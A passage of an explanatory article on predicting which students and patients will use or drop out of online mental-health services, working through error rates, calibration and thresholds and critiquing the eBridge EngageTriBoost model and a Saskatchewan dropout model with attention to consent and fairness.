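# Predicting who will use mental-health services: the risks of flagging students and patients as likely to engage or drop out

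## What engagement prediction is and how it goes wrong

Engagement prediction uses statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to use a mental-health service. Engagement here means measurable use, such as logging in, writing to a counsellor, finishing a lesson or attending an appointment. A computer compares the answers and log-in records of people who were already offered the service with what they went on to do, then applies the patterns it finds to the next person. Much of the research concerns online services, from self-guided courses in cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment that trains people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits) to counselling by chat or email. Clinics forecast missed appointments in a similar way, and some universities use such models to choose which students a wellbeing team should contact.

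Engagement prediction often uses intimate information. A student may answer questions about drinking or suicidal thoughts to get help, and a model then uses the same answers to predict whether that student will log in.

### Why services want the predictions

Many people who could have online help never start it, and many who start soon stop. Rackoff and Newman (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Uptake to an Online Self‐Guided Intervention*, cite a review of self-guided programmes in everyday use. The share of people who made even minimal use of them, such as logging in once, ranged from 21% to 84% and averaged 56%. At THIS WAY UP, a government-funded Australian online service for anxiety and depression, people enrolled in treatment about 72,000 times between mid-2015 and the end of 2021. Bassilios, Scurrah and colleagues (2026), in *Australian Digital Mental Health Services for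 Anxiety and Depression*, found that 76% of those enrolments led to a start and that 46% of the starters completed at least two-thirds of the lessons, so only about one enrolment in three got that far.

Many patients don't use a mental-health app even when a therapist recommends it. *Real-world data on uptake and use of digital mental health interventions* (Neubert, Sünkel and colleagues, 2026) followed 150 patients at a German clinic who were waiting for face-to-face therapy and had a prescription for an app matched to their diagnosis. Of the 133 whom interviewers reached four weeks later, 56% had redeemed the prescription, 36% had activated the app and 29% had used it.

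Much of the interest in prediction comes from the cost of staff time. A programme without therapists is cheap to run, but not if a coach has to phone every user. Phoning only the users most likely to leave might keep the cost down. Baee, Eberle and colleagues (2024) make this case for digital health programmes in *Early Attrition Prediction for Web-Based Interpretation Bias Modification to Reduce Anxious Thinking*, and they put dropout from such programmes at 30% to 90%.

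### From answers to a flag

Engagement prediction usually starts with the intake questionnaire, which a person answers before a service begins. Rackoff and Newman tried to predict which of 301 stressed American students would open an online stress programme (158 did). They used age, gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, year and region of study, scores for symptoms such as depression and insomnia, alcohol use, current treatment, and one yes-or-no question about interest in treatment. Cho, Eisenberg and colleagues (2026), in *EngageTriBoost*, used 108 intake answers to predict which students would log in to a counselling site. Once a person has started, predictions can also draw on the service's own records. Baee and colleagues used the time people spent on each page, the hour of the day, the type of device and the delay between tasks, which mattered more to their dropout predictions than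 symptom scores did. Clinics can also use past attendance.

Bremer, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Process for the Analysis of User Journeys*, describe the steps from raw log to prediction, using data from 151 people on an online insomnia course. They first arranged the log into a table with one row per person per day, counting log-ins and averaging repeated diary entries. They made sure to keep 25 features suggested by expert knowledge, such as the number of days a person took over the introductory lesson. They then combined each person's days into a single row, discarded columns with too many gaps, and filled the remaining gaps. The best-performing version filled them with values from similar users. The researchers trained a learning algorithm on nine-tenths of the people, tested its predictions on the other tenth, and rotated the groups until everyone had been in the test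 group. Testing on new people matters because a model can memorise the ones it learned from. One of Rackoff and Newman's models classified 88% of its training students correctly but only 61% of new ones.

An engagement model gives each person a score, usually a probability between 0 and 1. To decide whom to act on, a service needs a threshold, and it flags everyone who scores above it. Rackoff and Newman chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is the share of service users correctly flagged plus the share of non-users correctly left unflagged, minus one. This gives the two error rates equal weight, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does.

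### Counting the errors

Suppose a university offers an online programme to 100 students, and 40 of them will never open it. The model flags students it predicts will never open it. The base rate, meaning the share of the whole group for whom the outcome happens, is 40%.

| | Never opens the programme | Opens the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (48) | 30 | 18 |
| Not flagged (52) | 10 | 42 |

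The 18 flagged students who do open it are false positives, people flagged for an outcome that does not happen. The 10 unflagged students who never open it are false negatives, people who were not flagged but for whom the outcome does happen.

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 42 of 60, or 70%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Here that is 62.5%, because 30 of the 48 flagged students never open the programme. Staff working through the list of flagged students would find that the prediction was wrong for more than a third of them.

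Accuracy is the share of all 100 students whom the model classifies correctly, here 72%. It can make a poor model look good. If only 20 of the 100 students were never going to start, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 15 of those 20, along with 24 of the 80 who do start. Its accuracy would be almost unchanged at 71%, but its positive predictive value would fall to 38%, so most flags would be wrong. A model that flagged nobody would be 80% accurate. Baee and colleagues warn that accuracy alone is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other.

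These figures all change with the threshold, but AUC ("area under the curve") does not. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 100 students in the table form 2,400 pairs of one student who never starts and one who does, and an AUC of 0.75 would mean that the model ranks 1,800 of those pairs correctly. On the insomnia course, Bremer and colleagues got an AUC of about 0.6 from the first two lessons, when the service had the most time to act, and values as high as 0.9 later on.

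AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. When a well-calibrated model gives students a 30% chance of never starting, about 30 in 100 of them never start. Halving every probability would not change the AUC, but a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag anyone.

Results are often less certain than a single figure suggests. Rackoff and Newman's best model reached an AUC of 0.70, a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 66% on the 67 students they had held back for testing. A false positive was a student the model predicted would open the programme but who did not. The percentages correspond to about 11 false positives and 9 false negatives, so a few different students would have changed the results noticeably. Much of the model's accuracy came from the question about interest in treatment, which on its own would have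 sorted 192 of the 301 students correctly, or 64%, against the model's 70% on its test group.

Whether a flag is an error also depends on when one checks. By the twelfth week, 60 of the 116 German patients whom interviewers still reached had used their app since the first call. A flag that marks a patient as a non-user could therefore be correct in the first month and a false positive in the third.

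A dropout model can be much less accurate when applied to new people. Baee and colleagues built dropout models for three studies of the same kind of online anxiety training, all run on one website. Within each study, their preferred algorithm reached an AUC between 0.84 and 0.93. When they trained on the first study and tested on the third, none of eight algorithms scored above 0.60, and some scored just below 0.50. Training on the third study and testing on the first worked much better (0.82 for a simple logistic regression), possibly because the third study was the largest.

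That third study, a trial called Calm Thinking, also used a live algorithm to sort people by dropout risk after their first session. Eberle, Baee and colleagues (2025) report in *Behavioral engagement patterns and psychosocial outcomes in web-based interpretation bias training* that the algorithm did no better than chance. The figure of 0.93 came from an analysis done after the trial ended, when the outcomes were already known.

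### Engagement, need and benefit

An engagement score estimates whether a person will use a service. It does not measure how much the person needs help or predict whether they will get better, though it can be mistaken for either.

Distress is linked to more use of services in some studies and less in others. Neubert and colleagues found that patients with lower well-being were somewhat more likely to redeem their prescription. Rackoff and Newman found that distress made no significant difference to uptake among their students, but they review an Australian study of 15,882 adults that found higher uptake among the less distressed. In *Feasibility, acceptance, user satisfaction, and differences between users and non-users* (2026), a study of online counselling at six German universities, Hug, Schiel and colleagues note that little is known about whether student users and non-users of such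 services differ in their symptoms. A service therefore cannot assume that the people who stay away are fine, or that they are the worst off. *An Integrated Multilevel Mental Health Support System for University Students* (2026) includes the conjecture that students with severe problems may never open a support app, and that those whom the app identifies as at high risk may not want to contact a helper.

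Sometimes people stop because they have what they came for. At MindSpot, another Australian online service, only 27% of the people who completed an assessment enrolled in treatment, but Bassilios and colleagues note that about 67% of MindSpot's users said an assessment was their main need. A model trained to predict enrolment would class many of those people as failing to engage.

More use of a programme does not reliably mean more improvement, although nobody benefits directly from a programme they never open. Eberle and colleagues divided 697 anxious adults in the Calm Thinking trial into a group that generally spent more time on the tasks and a group that spent less, and the first group did not improve more in anxiety. Time is an ambiguous measure, since a slow user may be absorbed or distracted. By contrast, Neubert and colleagues found that well-being changed differently over twelve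 weeks in patients who used a prescribed app and patients who did not, whereas merely redeeming the prescription made no such difference. But the patients chose for themselves whether to use the app, and by the twelfth week the two groups' well-being did not differ significantly.

### What a service can do with the flag

The same score can lead to very different actions. The table below shows four uses of the invented model, with its 18 false positives and 10 false negatives. For the clinic that reassigns slots, the outcome is missing an appointment instead of never opening a programme. The marketer wants likely customers and so flags the other 52 students, which gives 10 false positives and 18 false negatives.

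| Use of the flag | Outcome flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer extra contact | Not using the service | 18 students get a message or call they did not need; the service pays in staff time | 10 students drift away without a call; they pay |
| Withhold or ration the offer | Not using the service | 18 students who would have used the service never get it; they pay | 10 places go unused; the service and people in the queue pay |
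| Give the slot to someone else | Missing the appointment | 18 patients arrive to find their slot gone or double-booked; they pay | 10 hours stand empty; the clinic and people on the waiting list pay |
| Market to the person | Signing up | 10 people see adverts for something they will not buy; the company pays for the adverts, the people in privacy | 18 likely customers see no advert; the company loses sales |

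Researchers most often propose using the predictions to offer extra contact. Rackoff and Newman suggest text reminders or motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that draws out a person's own reasons for change, and Cho and colleagues suggest reminders or a counsellor's call. A wrong flag does the student little harm here, unless the message reveals that someone has been drawing conclusions from private answers. A bigger concern is that the contact may not work. *Web-Based Interpretation Bias Training to Reduce Anxiety* (Eberle, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) reports the Calm Thinking trial, which randomly assigned people flagged as high-risk to either four short weekly check-ins with a coach or no coaching. Coaching did not significantly reduce dropout or improve outcomes, and many participants never interacted with their coach. Because the flags were no better than chance, the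 trial doesn't show whether coaching would help people who really were about to leave.

Success also muddies the record. If a reminder persuades a flagged student to log in, the data will show a false positive.

Rackoff and Newman suggest instead sending people who are unlikely to use a programme to a different kind of help, though they note that not every setting has one. Where there is none, referring people elsewhere amounts to refusing them help. Wrong predictions are hard to detect, because nobody can observe whether a person would have used a programme they were never offered. These errors may also affect some groups more than others. In Rackoff and Newman's sample, 37% of the men opened the programme, against 56% of the women, so a rationing rule built on such data would tend to turn men away more often. The argument for rationing is weak for a self-guided course, where one more user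 costs almost nothing, and stronger for a therapist's time.

Reassigning a slot differs from rationing because the patient already has a booking and may have planned the day around it. If it wrongly predicted a no-show, the clinic at least finds out when the patient arrives. In marketing, even correct predictions harm people's privacy, because a company that uses intake answers to choose its audience has used the answers of everyone it scored.

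If the probabilities are well calibrated, the harm from each kind of error determines the threshold. Let F be the harm from a false positive, M the harm from a false negative and p the predicted probability of the outcome. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F if a person is flagged and p × M if they are not, so flagging does less expected harm when p is greater than F / (F + M). If losing a student unnoticed is nine times as bad as sending a needless text, the service should text anyone with more than a 10% chance of dropping out. If turning a patient away is four times as bad as leaving an hour empty, the clinic should give away a slot only when the chance of a missed appointment is above 80%.

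The formula does not specify whose losses to count. A clinic that counts its empty hours in full but gives almost no weight to a displaced patient's wasted journey will set a very low threshold and give away the slots of many people who would have come.

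## The eBridge model: predicting which at-risk students will use online counselling

Cho and colleagues built a model called EngageTriBoost from 108 intake answers to predict which students will log in to online counselling. Their data come from a trial of eBridge (Electronic Bridge to Mental Health Services), an online programme that tried to steer American students at risk of suicide into treatment. Most of the students who could have used its counselling never logged in. Wrong predictions matter more here because these students may be suicidal.

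### The trial

In *Electronic Bridge to Mental Health for College Students*, King, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022) report emailing 178,879 students at four US universities between 2015 and 2018. About 40,300 filled in the screening questionnaire. The researchers classed students as at elevated risk if they had at least two of the following: a past suicide attempt, suicidal thoughts in the past year, a positive screen for depression, or heavy drinking. After they excluded students who were already in treatment or had not finished the survey, 3,363 at-risk students remained. A quarter of these had attempted suicide.

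The researchers randomly assigned 1,673 of the students to eBridge and 1,690 to a control group. Both groups could see contact details for local services. Students in the control group went straight to a page of personal feedback on their answers. Students in the eBridge group could choose whether to open their feedback, and they could also exchange messages with a counsellor who used motivational interviewing. The counsellors helped students find therapy but did not provide it. They could read a student's screening answers but did not know the student's name. If a student did not write, the counsellor wrote first, and stopped after two messages without a reply.

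Of the 1,673 students in the eBridge group, 627 (37.5%) logged in to the counselling site, 355 (21.2%) posted at least one message, and 168 (10.0%) posted two or more. Six months later, 31.1% of the eBridge group had received therapy or medication, compared with 31.9% of the control group. The two groups also did not differ significantly in depression, drinking, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts.

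In an earlier pilot, *Online Suicide Risk Screening and Intervention with College Students* (2015), King, Eisenberg and colleagues tested eBridge on 76 students at one university. More of the eBridge group than the comparison group got treatment within two months, even after the researchers excluded the 12 students who had written to a counsellor. They suggested that just having the option of counselling might have helped. But in a group of 76, a few students can produce a difference by chance, and the larger trial with 3,363 students did not find the same difference.

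### Why the students who wrote did better

King and colleagues found that students who wrote to a counsellor were more likely to get treatment than those in the control group. The odds of getting treatment (the share who did divided by the share who did not) were 47% higher for students who posted one message and 57% higher for those who posted two or more.

Students chose for themselves whether to write, and the ones who did were already different, so this result may not mean that counselling worked for them. Before the programme began, 62% of them reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 54% of the others. They also had higher depression scores and rated themselves readier to seek professional help (4.8 against 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 10). The researchers list depression, but not readiness, among the variables they adjusted for in this comparison.

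The students who never wrote had 17% lower odds of treatment than the control group, but it would be odd if an optional message service had caused this. The control group includes both students who would have written, given the chance, and students who would not, and nobody can tell which are which. A simpler explanation is that the students who write were already more likely to seek treatment. If so, they would have higher odds of treatment than the control group, and the non-writers would have lower odds, even if the messages did nothing. That is the pattern in the data, and the two differences roughly cancel over the whole eBridge group.

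eBridge may really have discouraged some students, too. The control group saw its feedback automatically, but students in the eBridge group had to click to open theirs, and 28% never did. The researchers suspect that this extra click may have weakened the programme.

Random assignment allows a fairer estimate of what writing to a counsellor did for the students who wrote. If eBridge could change outcomes only through that writing, the whole difference between the groups, 0.8 percentage points in the control group's favour, must have come from the 21% of students who wrote. Dividing 0.8 by 0.21 gives a loss of about 4 points among them. Sampling error makes this estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 20 points worse to 13 points better, so writing may or may not have benefited these students. King and colleagues say that the better outcomes among writers do not amount to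 an effect of eBridge.

So some of the students a model correctly picked out as likely writers would have sought help anyway.

### How EngageTriBoost works

EngageTriBoost combines three programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which all build boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions, such as whether a student's depression score is above 15, and gives the same prediction to everyone who ends up on the same branch. Boosting builds hundreds of trees in sequence, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The three programs grow their trees differently, so their errors differ somewhat.

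A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then combines the three predictions into one. It has to learn how much weight to give each program, and a program will look too accurate on students it was trained on. Cho and colleagues therefore split the training students into five groups and predicted the outcomes in each group with trees trained only on the other four.

The 108 inputs cover demographics, depression, suicidal thoughts, alcohol, misuse of prescription drugs, and how much stigma students attach to treatment. The researchers discarded questions that more than 80% of students had left blank and filled most of the other gaps with values from the five most similar students, so a question could stay in the model even if most of its answers were estimates.

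Cho and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the students and tested it on the other 20%, about 335 people. Because most students never logged in, a model could do well in training by mostly predicting that students wouldn't log in. To prevent this, the researchers used SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), which adds artificial students to the smaller group. Each artificial student's answers lie between those of two similar real students who logged in. The test group contained only real students.

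Oversampling makes log-ins more common in the training data than they really are, so the model will tend to overestimate the chance of one. A service would have to correct this before using the probabilities to set a threshold. Cho and colleagues write that their model is better calibrated than the individual models, but they report no measure that compares predicted probabilities with observed rates.

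### The log-in predictions

In this part of the study, the model flags students it predicts will log in, so a false positive is a flagged student who never does. On the test students, EngageTriBoost had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.40. Among 1,000 students like those in the trial, 375 would log in. The model would flag 150 of them and miss 225. It would also flag 150 students who never log in, because half of its flags are wrong.

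The table shows the same calculation for two of Cho and colleagues' comparison models and for a rule predicting that nobody will log in. A support vector machine is an algorithm that looks for the best boundary between two groups.

| Method | Flagged, and log in | Flagged, but never log in | Not flagged, but log in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngageTriBoost | 150 | 150 | 225 | 0.64 |
| Support vector machine | 244 | 298 | 131 | 0.61 |
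| XGBoost alone | 68 | 62 | 307 | 0.67 |
| "Nobody logs in" | 0 | 0 | 375 | 0.625 |

Predicting that nobody will log in needs no questionnaire and is right for 62.5% of students. EngageTriBoost is only slightly better, at 64%, because of its precision. When half of all flags are wrong, flagging adds as many errors as it removes, so it is no more accurate than predicting that nobody will log in.

Even the 1.5-point gain may not be real, because the share of students who logged in may have been lower in the test group than in the whole trial. Cho and colleagues do not report that share, but the accuracy, precision and recall of the eight models they tested imply values between 32% and 36%. In such a group the rule would have been right for 64% to 68% of students, at least as often as EngageTriBoost.

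XGBoost, one of the two most accurate models, correctly identifies only 68 of the 375 students who log in, while the support vector machine, one of the least accurate, identifies 244. Choosing between them on accuracy would therefore mean using the model that misses most of these students.

Cho and colleagues give more weight to the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, than to accuracy. They write that EngageTriBoost was consistently superior on F1, but in their table its score for predicting log-ins is 0.44, below logistic regression at 0.48 and the support vector machine at 0.54. EngageTriBoost has the highest AUC, 0.67, but three simpler models reached 0.66 and the margin of error is about 0.03. The intake answers therefore have some predictive value, enough to rank a student who logs in above one who doesn't about two times in three, but combining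 three programs added little.

### The 84% figure

EngageTriBoost's main result is an accuracy of 84% at predicting whether students will post no messages, one message, or two or more. In the trial, 1,318 of the 1,673 students posted nothing, so predicting that nobody would post would be correct for 78.8% of them. EngageTriBoost improves on that by about five points, but its accuracy was measured in a group of 335, which gives a margin of error of about four points either way, so the improvement could be quite small.

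Judged by AUC, message posting is harder to predict than logging in. The AUC for posting is 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50, and none of the other seven models got above 0.56. Cho and colleagues conclude the opposite, and they suggest that posting depends on more stable psychological traits while logging in depends on things like spare time. Accuracy is higher for posting, but mainly because posting is rarer, which makes "no" a safer guess.

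King and colleagues' data suggest that the answers help so little because students who wrote and students who did not gave similar ones. Those who wrote had an average depression score of 13.5 out of 27, against 12.7 for those who did not, and scores within each group varied far more than that. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random writer would have a higher depression score than a random non-writer only about 54% of the time. For readiness to seek professional help, the figure is about 57%. A model can combine many weak predictors, but even the statistically significant ones in this trial were weak.

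The recall reported for posting is also inconsistent with an accuracy of 84%. Cho and colleagues describe their figures as macro-averaged, meaning they calculate recall for each of the three classes and take the plain average. They report a recall of 1.00, which requires the model to find practically everyone in every class. Its accuracy would then be above 98%.

The most likely explanation is that the precision and recall describe only the students who post nothing. This fits the support vector machine's precision of 0.75, recall of 1.00 and accuracy of 0.76, which are about what one would get by labelling every student a non-poster in a group where three-quarters post nothing.

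On that reading, EngageTriBoost's recall of 1.00 means that it correctly labels all the students who stay silent, and its precision of 0.82 means that 18% of the students it labels as silent actually write. Among 1,000 students, it would label about 961 as silent. It would miss about 173 of the 212 who write and find at most 39. Its accuracy would be up to 83%, close to the reported figure.

Only a confusion matrix, a table that counts predicted classes against actual ones, could settle the matter, and Cho and colleagues do not give one. It is also not quite clear which students the model covers. They define one outcome as posting "among those who logged in". If they tested the model only on students who had logged in, 84% would be a large improvement, because just 43% of those students posted nothing. The precision of about 0.75 that most of the other models reached suggests that the test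 covered everyone, and so does the AUC.

Part of the confusion comes from the 21.2% figure, which is the share of all eBridge students who posted at least one message. Cho and colleagues describe it as the share of logged-in students who posted one message, but in the trial, 57% of logged-in students posted.

### What the explanations explain

Cho and colleagues value EngageTriBoost partly because they can explain its predictions. They use SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method based on the theory of how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. For each student, SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction for all students, and divides it among the student's answers. An answer's effect can depend on which other answers the model already has, so SHAP averages that effect over the different orders in which the answers could be added.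 Averaging the size of each question's contributions over all students shows which questions the model relies on most.

Chronic pain, suicidal thoughts and trouble concentrating raised the predicted likelihood of logging in. Greater stigma, heavy drinking and blackouts lowered it, though guilt after drinking raised it. Sex contributed most to the predictions for posting, with women getting higher predictions. Older age, long-lasting sadness and difficulty controlling one's drinking also raised them.

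SHAP shows how a model uses students' answers to make its predictions, whether or not those predictions are accurate. The model of message posting has an AUC of 0.52, so it barely separates students who write from students who do not. Cho and colleagues nevertheless interpret its SHAP explanations as insights into behaviour, suggesting, for example, that students who feel conflicted about their drinking seek out help. That may be true, but a model that performs at about the level of guessing is weak evidence for it.

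The log-in model deserves more attention, and its explanations raise a question about race. Being White raised the prediction compared with being Black, American Indian or Pacific Islander. Cho and colleagues say that White students logged in more often than students in these groups, but they do not report log-in rates by race. Some of these groups were also small. The trial's percentages imply that its 1,673 students included about 42 American Indian and 18 Pacific Islander students.

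King and colleagues found that 29.1% of Asian students and 18.8% of White students posted at least one message, and that each group differed significantly from the rest of the sample. (Students could choose more than one race.) About 27% of the students who did not identify as White posted. *Engagement With Personalized Feedback for Emotional Distress Among College Students* (Horwitz, Hong and colleagues, 2022) examined which of the same 1,673 students opened their feedback on distress. It found no significant difference by race or gender, and few factors of any kind that distinguished the 28% who never looked at it.

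The three results differ for the same group of students, but they do not directly contradict one another, since logging in and writing are different acts and the SHAP comparison does not mention Asian students. A university that used the log-in explanations to judge who engages would expect the most engagement from White students, who were less likely than others to write to a counsellor.

The oversampling may have made the racial pattern stronger. Cho and colleagues did not balance the artificial students by race, sex or age, which they warn can amplify differences between groups. Black students would tend to get more messages if a university sent extra ones to students with low scores, but less help if it reserved counsellors for students with high scores.

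### Flagging students in real time

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested EngageTriBoost on data from anywhere else, that they treat engagement as a single fixed outcome although it changes over time, and that SHAP shows associations, not causes. They still propose that the model could flag students in real time to trigger the reminders or counsellor's calls. It can't currently do that, because all its inputs come from the questionnaire at the start, so a student's score would never change. They suggest adding smartphone behaviour or sensor data later, which would mean collecting still more private information from people at risk of suicide.

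For reminders, the model would have to flag students who are unlikely to log in. Reversing the log-in predictions, it would flag 700 out of 1,000 students, 475 of whom would never log in. The other 225 would get a reminder they did not need, which would do them little harm. The worse errors would be among the 300 unflagged students, because 150 of them would never log in and would get no reminder, though they are at-risk students the university meant to reach. Since an automated message costs almost nothing, the university would do better to write to everyone.

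eBridge already did so. Its counsellors sent up to two messages to every student who had not written, and most students still stayed away. A flag that triggers a reminder would therefore repeat, for fewer students, something that had not worked well for all of them. A phone call might work better, but the counsellors did not know who the students were, and a service that could ring them would have to give up that anonymity.

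Using the flag the other way round, to reserve counsellors' time for the students most likely to log in, would do more harm, because 225 of the 375 students who would have logged in would lose the chance.

eBridge did not increase the share of students who got treatment, so there is no strong reason to think that persuading more students to log in would.

Consent is a further difficulty. The invitation to the trial described a confidential research study that aimed to understand students' needs and test the usefulness of eBridge. That description arguably covers research on who used the programme, but it would not cover a live system that scored new students and acted on the scores. A university would need to ask those students for separate consent. Cho and colleagues call for informed consent, and for audits to check that the model treats groups fairly.

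### What kept students away

The students described barriers that a university could act on without predicting who will use counselling. Cho, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers to Digital Mental Health Services among College Students*, analysed messages between students and eBridge counsellors and students' comments in a later survey. Some students found communicating by text impersonal or even insincere. One remarked how easy it was "to just close the laptop screen" and carry on with the day. Others complained that the feedback was generic, the screen had too much text, or they could not elaborate on multiple-choice answers. Many said they had no time, and some worried about privacy.

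These comments have their own bias, since the messages come only from students who wrote and the survey comments only from those who answered. Students who never logged in are probably the least well represented. Still, the counsellors noticed something similar, and at one university they reported that a number of students had asked whether the counsellor was "a bot". King and colleagues suggest photos and short biographies of the counsellors, video calls, or an introduction to the programme from someone students already trust, such as an academic adviser. These changes would improve the service for everybody without requiring a score.

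### Changing the offer

A later, larger trial tested a different offer. Newman, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2026), in *Population-based RCT of a digital cognitive-behavioural guided self-help intervention*, screened 39,194 students at 26 US colleges for anxiety disorders, depression and eating disorders. They randomly assigned 6,205 who had one of these disorders or were at high risk of one to receive either a referral to campus counselling or an app with a self-help course in cognitive behavioural therapy and a coach who sent messages. *Training, supervision, and experience of coaches offering digital guided self-help* identifies the platform as SilverCloud, a commercial product. The researchers did not try to predict who would accept.

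Within six months, 74.4% of the students with the app had used the service, compared with 30.2% of those with a referral. Penn State's *Digital therapy outperforms referrals to campus clinics among college students* describes this as uptake "seven times greater", but that figure is the odds ratio, 6.7, rounded up. The share of students who used the service was about two and a half times as large.

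The two percentages reflect different amounts of effort. Students in the app group counted if they started the programme, whereas students in the referral group had to attend at least one therapy session or get a new prescription. Starting an app takes minutes, and students could download it on the spot, according to UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Digital therapy may outperform referrals to campus mental health clinics* (2026). Getting an appointment may take weeks. Researchers have no settled way to compare such figures. The review *Reach and uptake of digital mental health interventions* covered 90 studies of digital programmes for college students. Only 35 reported uptake, and they measured it in widely varying ways.

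The health results are a better test because both groups were measured in the same way. The odds of having any of the disorders were 20% lower in the app group after six weeks, 23% lower after six months and 18% lower after two years. Penn State puts the prevalence at 4.3%, 4.9% and 3.8% lower at these points. These gains are modest, but they are differences between randomly assigned groups, so they avoid the weakness of comparing eBridge's writers with its control group.

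Dropout remained a problem with the app. Students completed an average of 2.4 modules, out of six to eight for each condition, and received about 15 messages from their coach. The timing may also have favoured the app, because recruitment ran from October 2019 to November 2021, when the pandemic made it harder to see a counsellor in person.

The 74% is not directly comparable with eBridge's 37.5%. In the 26-college trial, researchers invited students who had screened positive and randomly assigned only those who were interested and consented, which removed many of the people who would have ignored the app. In the eBridge trial, students had agreed at the outset to a study that might include an optional programme, and the researchers assigned nearly everyone who qualified, interested or not. The 26-college trial also included students with milder problems, and it offered treatment itself,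 while eBridge offered a conversation about finding treatment. The comparison with the referral group is fairer, since both groups had shown the same initial interest, and it is strong evidence that the form of an offer affects how many students take it up.

Daniel Eisenberg, a health-policy researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked on all three projects: the eBridge trial, EngageTriBoost and the 26-college trial. On the Penn State team, Michelle Newman and a graduate student, Adam Calderon, plan to use the team's data to predict which students will benefit from digital programmes, rather than which will use them. Their trial suits that question better than eBridge's log-in records do because it assigned the app at random, so the researchers can compare similar students with and without it.

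## The Saskatchewan model: forecasting dropout from intake answers

Cho and colleagues tested their eBridge model on students from the same trial it was trained on. A service that adopts such a model will use it on later clients, and by then both they and the service may have changed. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (Sapkota, Dear and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test on later clients, using eleven years of records from a public service in Saskatchewan, Canada.

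The provincially funded Online Therapy Unit offers the Wellbeing Course to adults with depression or anxiety. The course has five lessons over about eight weeks, with homework and a therapist who mostly sends written messages but phones when needed. Applicants fill in a questionnaire and then talk by phone to a clinician, who refers them elsewhere if, for example, they are at high risk of suicide. The study covers 9,057 clients from November 2013 to December 2024. Of these, 5,867 (64.8%) finished all five lessons, 2,619 (28.9%) stopped after two to four, and 571 (6.3%) completed one lesson or none.

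The researchers built two logistic regressions, one to predict which clients complete all five lessons and one to predict which drop out early, completing at most one. Both use ten intake answers: age, gender, education, ethnicity, size of home town, relationship status, employment, other current mental-health treatment, and whether the client scored 10 or more on a depression questionnaire and on an anxiety questionnaire.

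The service asks clients to consent to research use of their data, and the researchers used de-identified records after the course. As with eBridge, flagging clients during the course would need separate consent.

### Testing the models on later clients

Sapkota and colleagues fitted the models to 6,495 clients who joined up to 2021, then applied them unchanged to 2,547 clients who joined from 2022 to 2024.

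| | Completion | Early dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, 2013–2021 | 65.7% | 6.1% |
| Observed rate, 2022–2024 | 62.4% | 6.9% |
| Average predicted rate, 2022–2024 | 66.9% | 5.9% |
| AUC, 2013–2021 | 0.624 | 0.643 |
| AUC, 2022–2024 | 0.643 | 0.601 |

The completion model's AUC is modest but no worse than in its training years. The early-dropout model got worse, and with a margin of error from 0.556 to 0.645, its AUC might be only slightly better than guessing.

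The researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Lower scores are better. The early-dropout model scored 0.064, the same score a model would get by giving every client a 6.9% risk. For completion, the score was 0.223, compared with about 0.235 for a model that gave every client the average completion rate.

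### How the predictions drifted

Calibration drift is a gap that develops over time between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed rates. To measure it, Sapkota and colleagues converted each prediction into log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and fitted a line relating these to what clients did. A perfectly calibrated model gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

For completion, the intercept was −0.25 and the slope 1.06, so the model overestimated nearly every client's chance of finishing by a few percentage points. Clients with a predicted chance of 70% had an actual chance of about 66%, and those with a predicted 50% had about 44%. For early dropout, the intercept was −0.917 and the slope 0.595. A slope well below 1 means the predictions were too extreme. Clients with a predicted risk of 2% had an actual risk of about 4%, and those with a predicted 15% had about 12%.

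A service can correct a uniform shift by resetting the model's baseline risk. If the predictors have changed in importance, it has to re-estimate the whole model. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of deaths in Silesian intensive-care units, uses the terms "level drift" for the uniform shift and "structural drift" for the change in the predictors' importance. The completion model shows level drift. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that resetting the baseline was more reliable for level drift than refitting the model to a small amount of recent data.

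The early-dropout model may have undergone structural drift, but the evidence is weak. Only about 176 of the later clients dropped out early, so some of the decline could be due to chance. A slope below 1 can also mean that a model fits peculiarities of the people in its training data.

Completion fell from 79% in 2014 to about 71% in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 the unit began sending symptom questionnaires every week instead of with each lesson. From then on, 60.0% of clients finished, compared with 70.9% before, and early dropout rose from 5.1% to 7.2%. But the pandemic began the same year, and mental-health care by phone and video grew quickly across Canada, so the records cannot show which change mattered. The models had no input for any of these changes, and most of the clients in their training data had joined before 2020, when completion was higher.

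A service using such a model would have to keep checking it. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes three surgical-risk models that researchers followed for ten years and recalibrated two, four and six times.

### Flagging the riskiest fifth

Sapkota and colleagues tested a rule that a service might use, flagging the fifth of clients with the highest predicted risk of early dropout. A false positive is a flagged client who completes at least two lessons. The counts below come from the published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

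| | Drops out early | Completes two or more lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (509) | 60 | 449 |
| Not flagged (2,038) | 116 | 1,922 |

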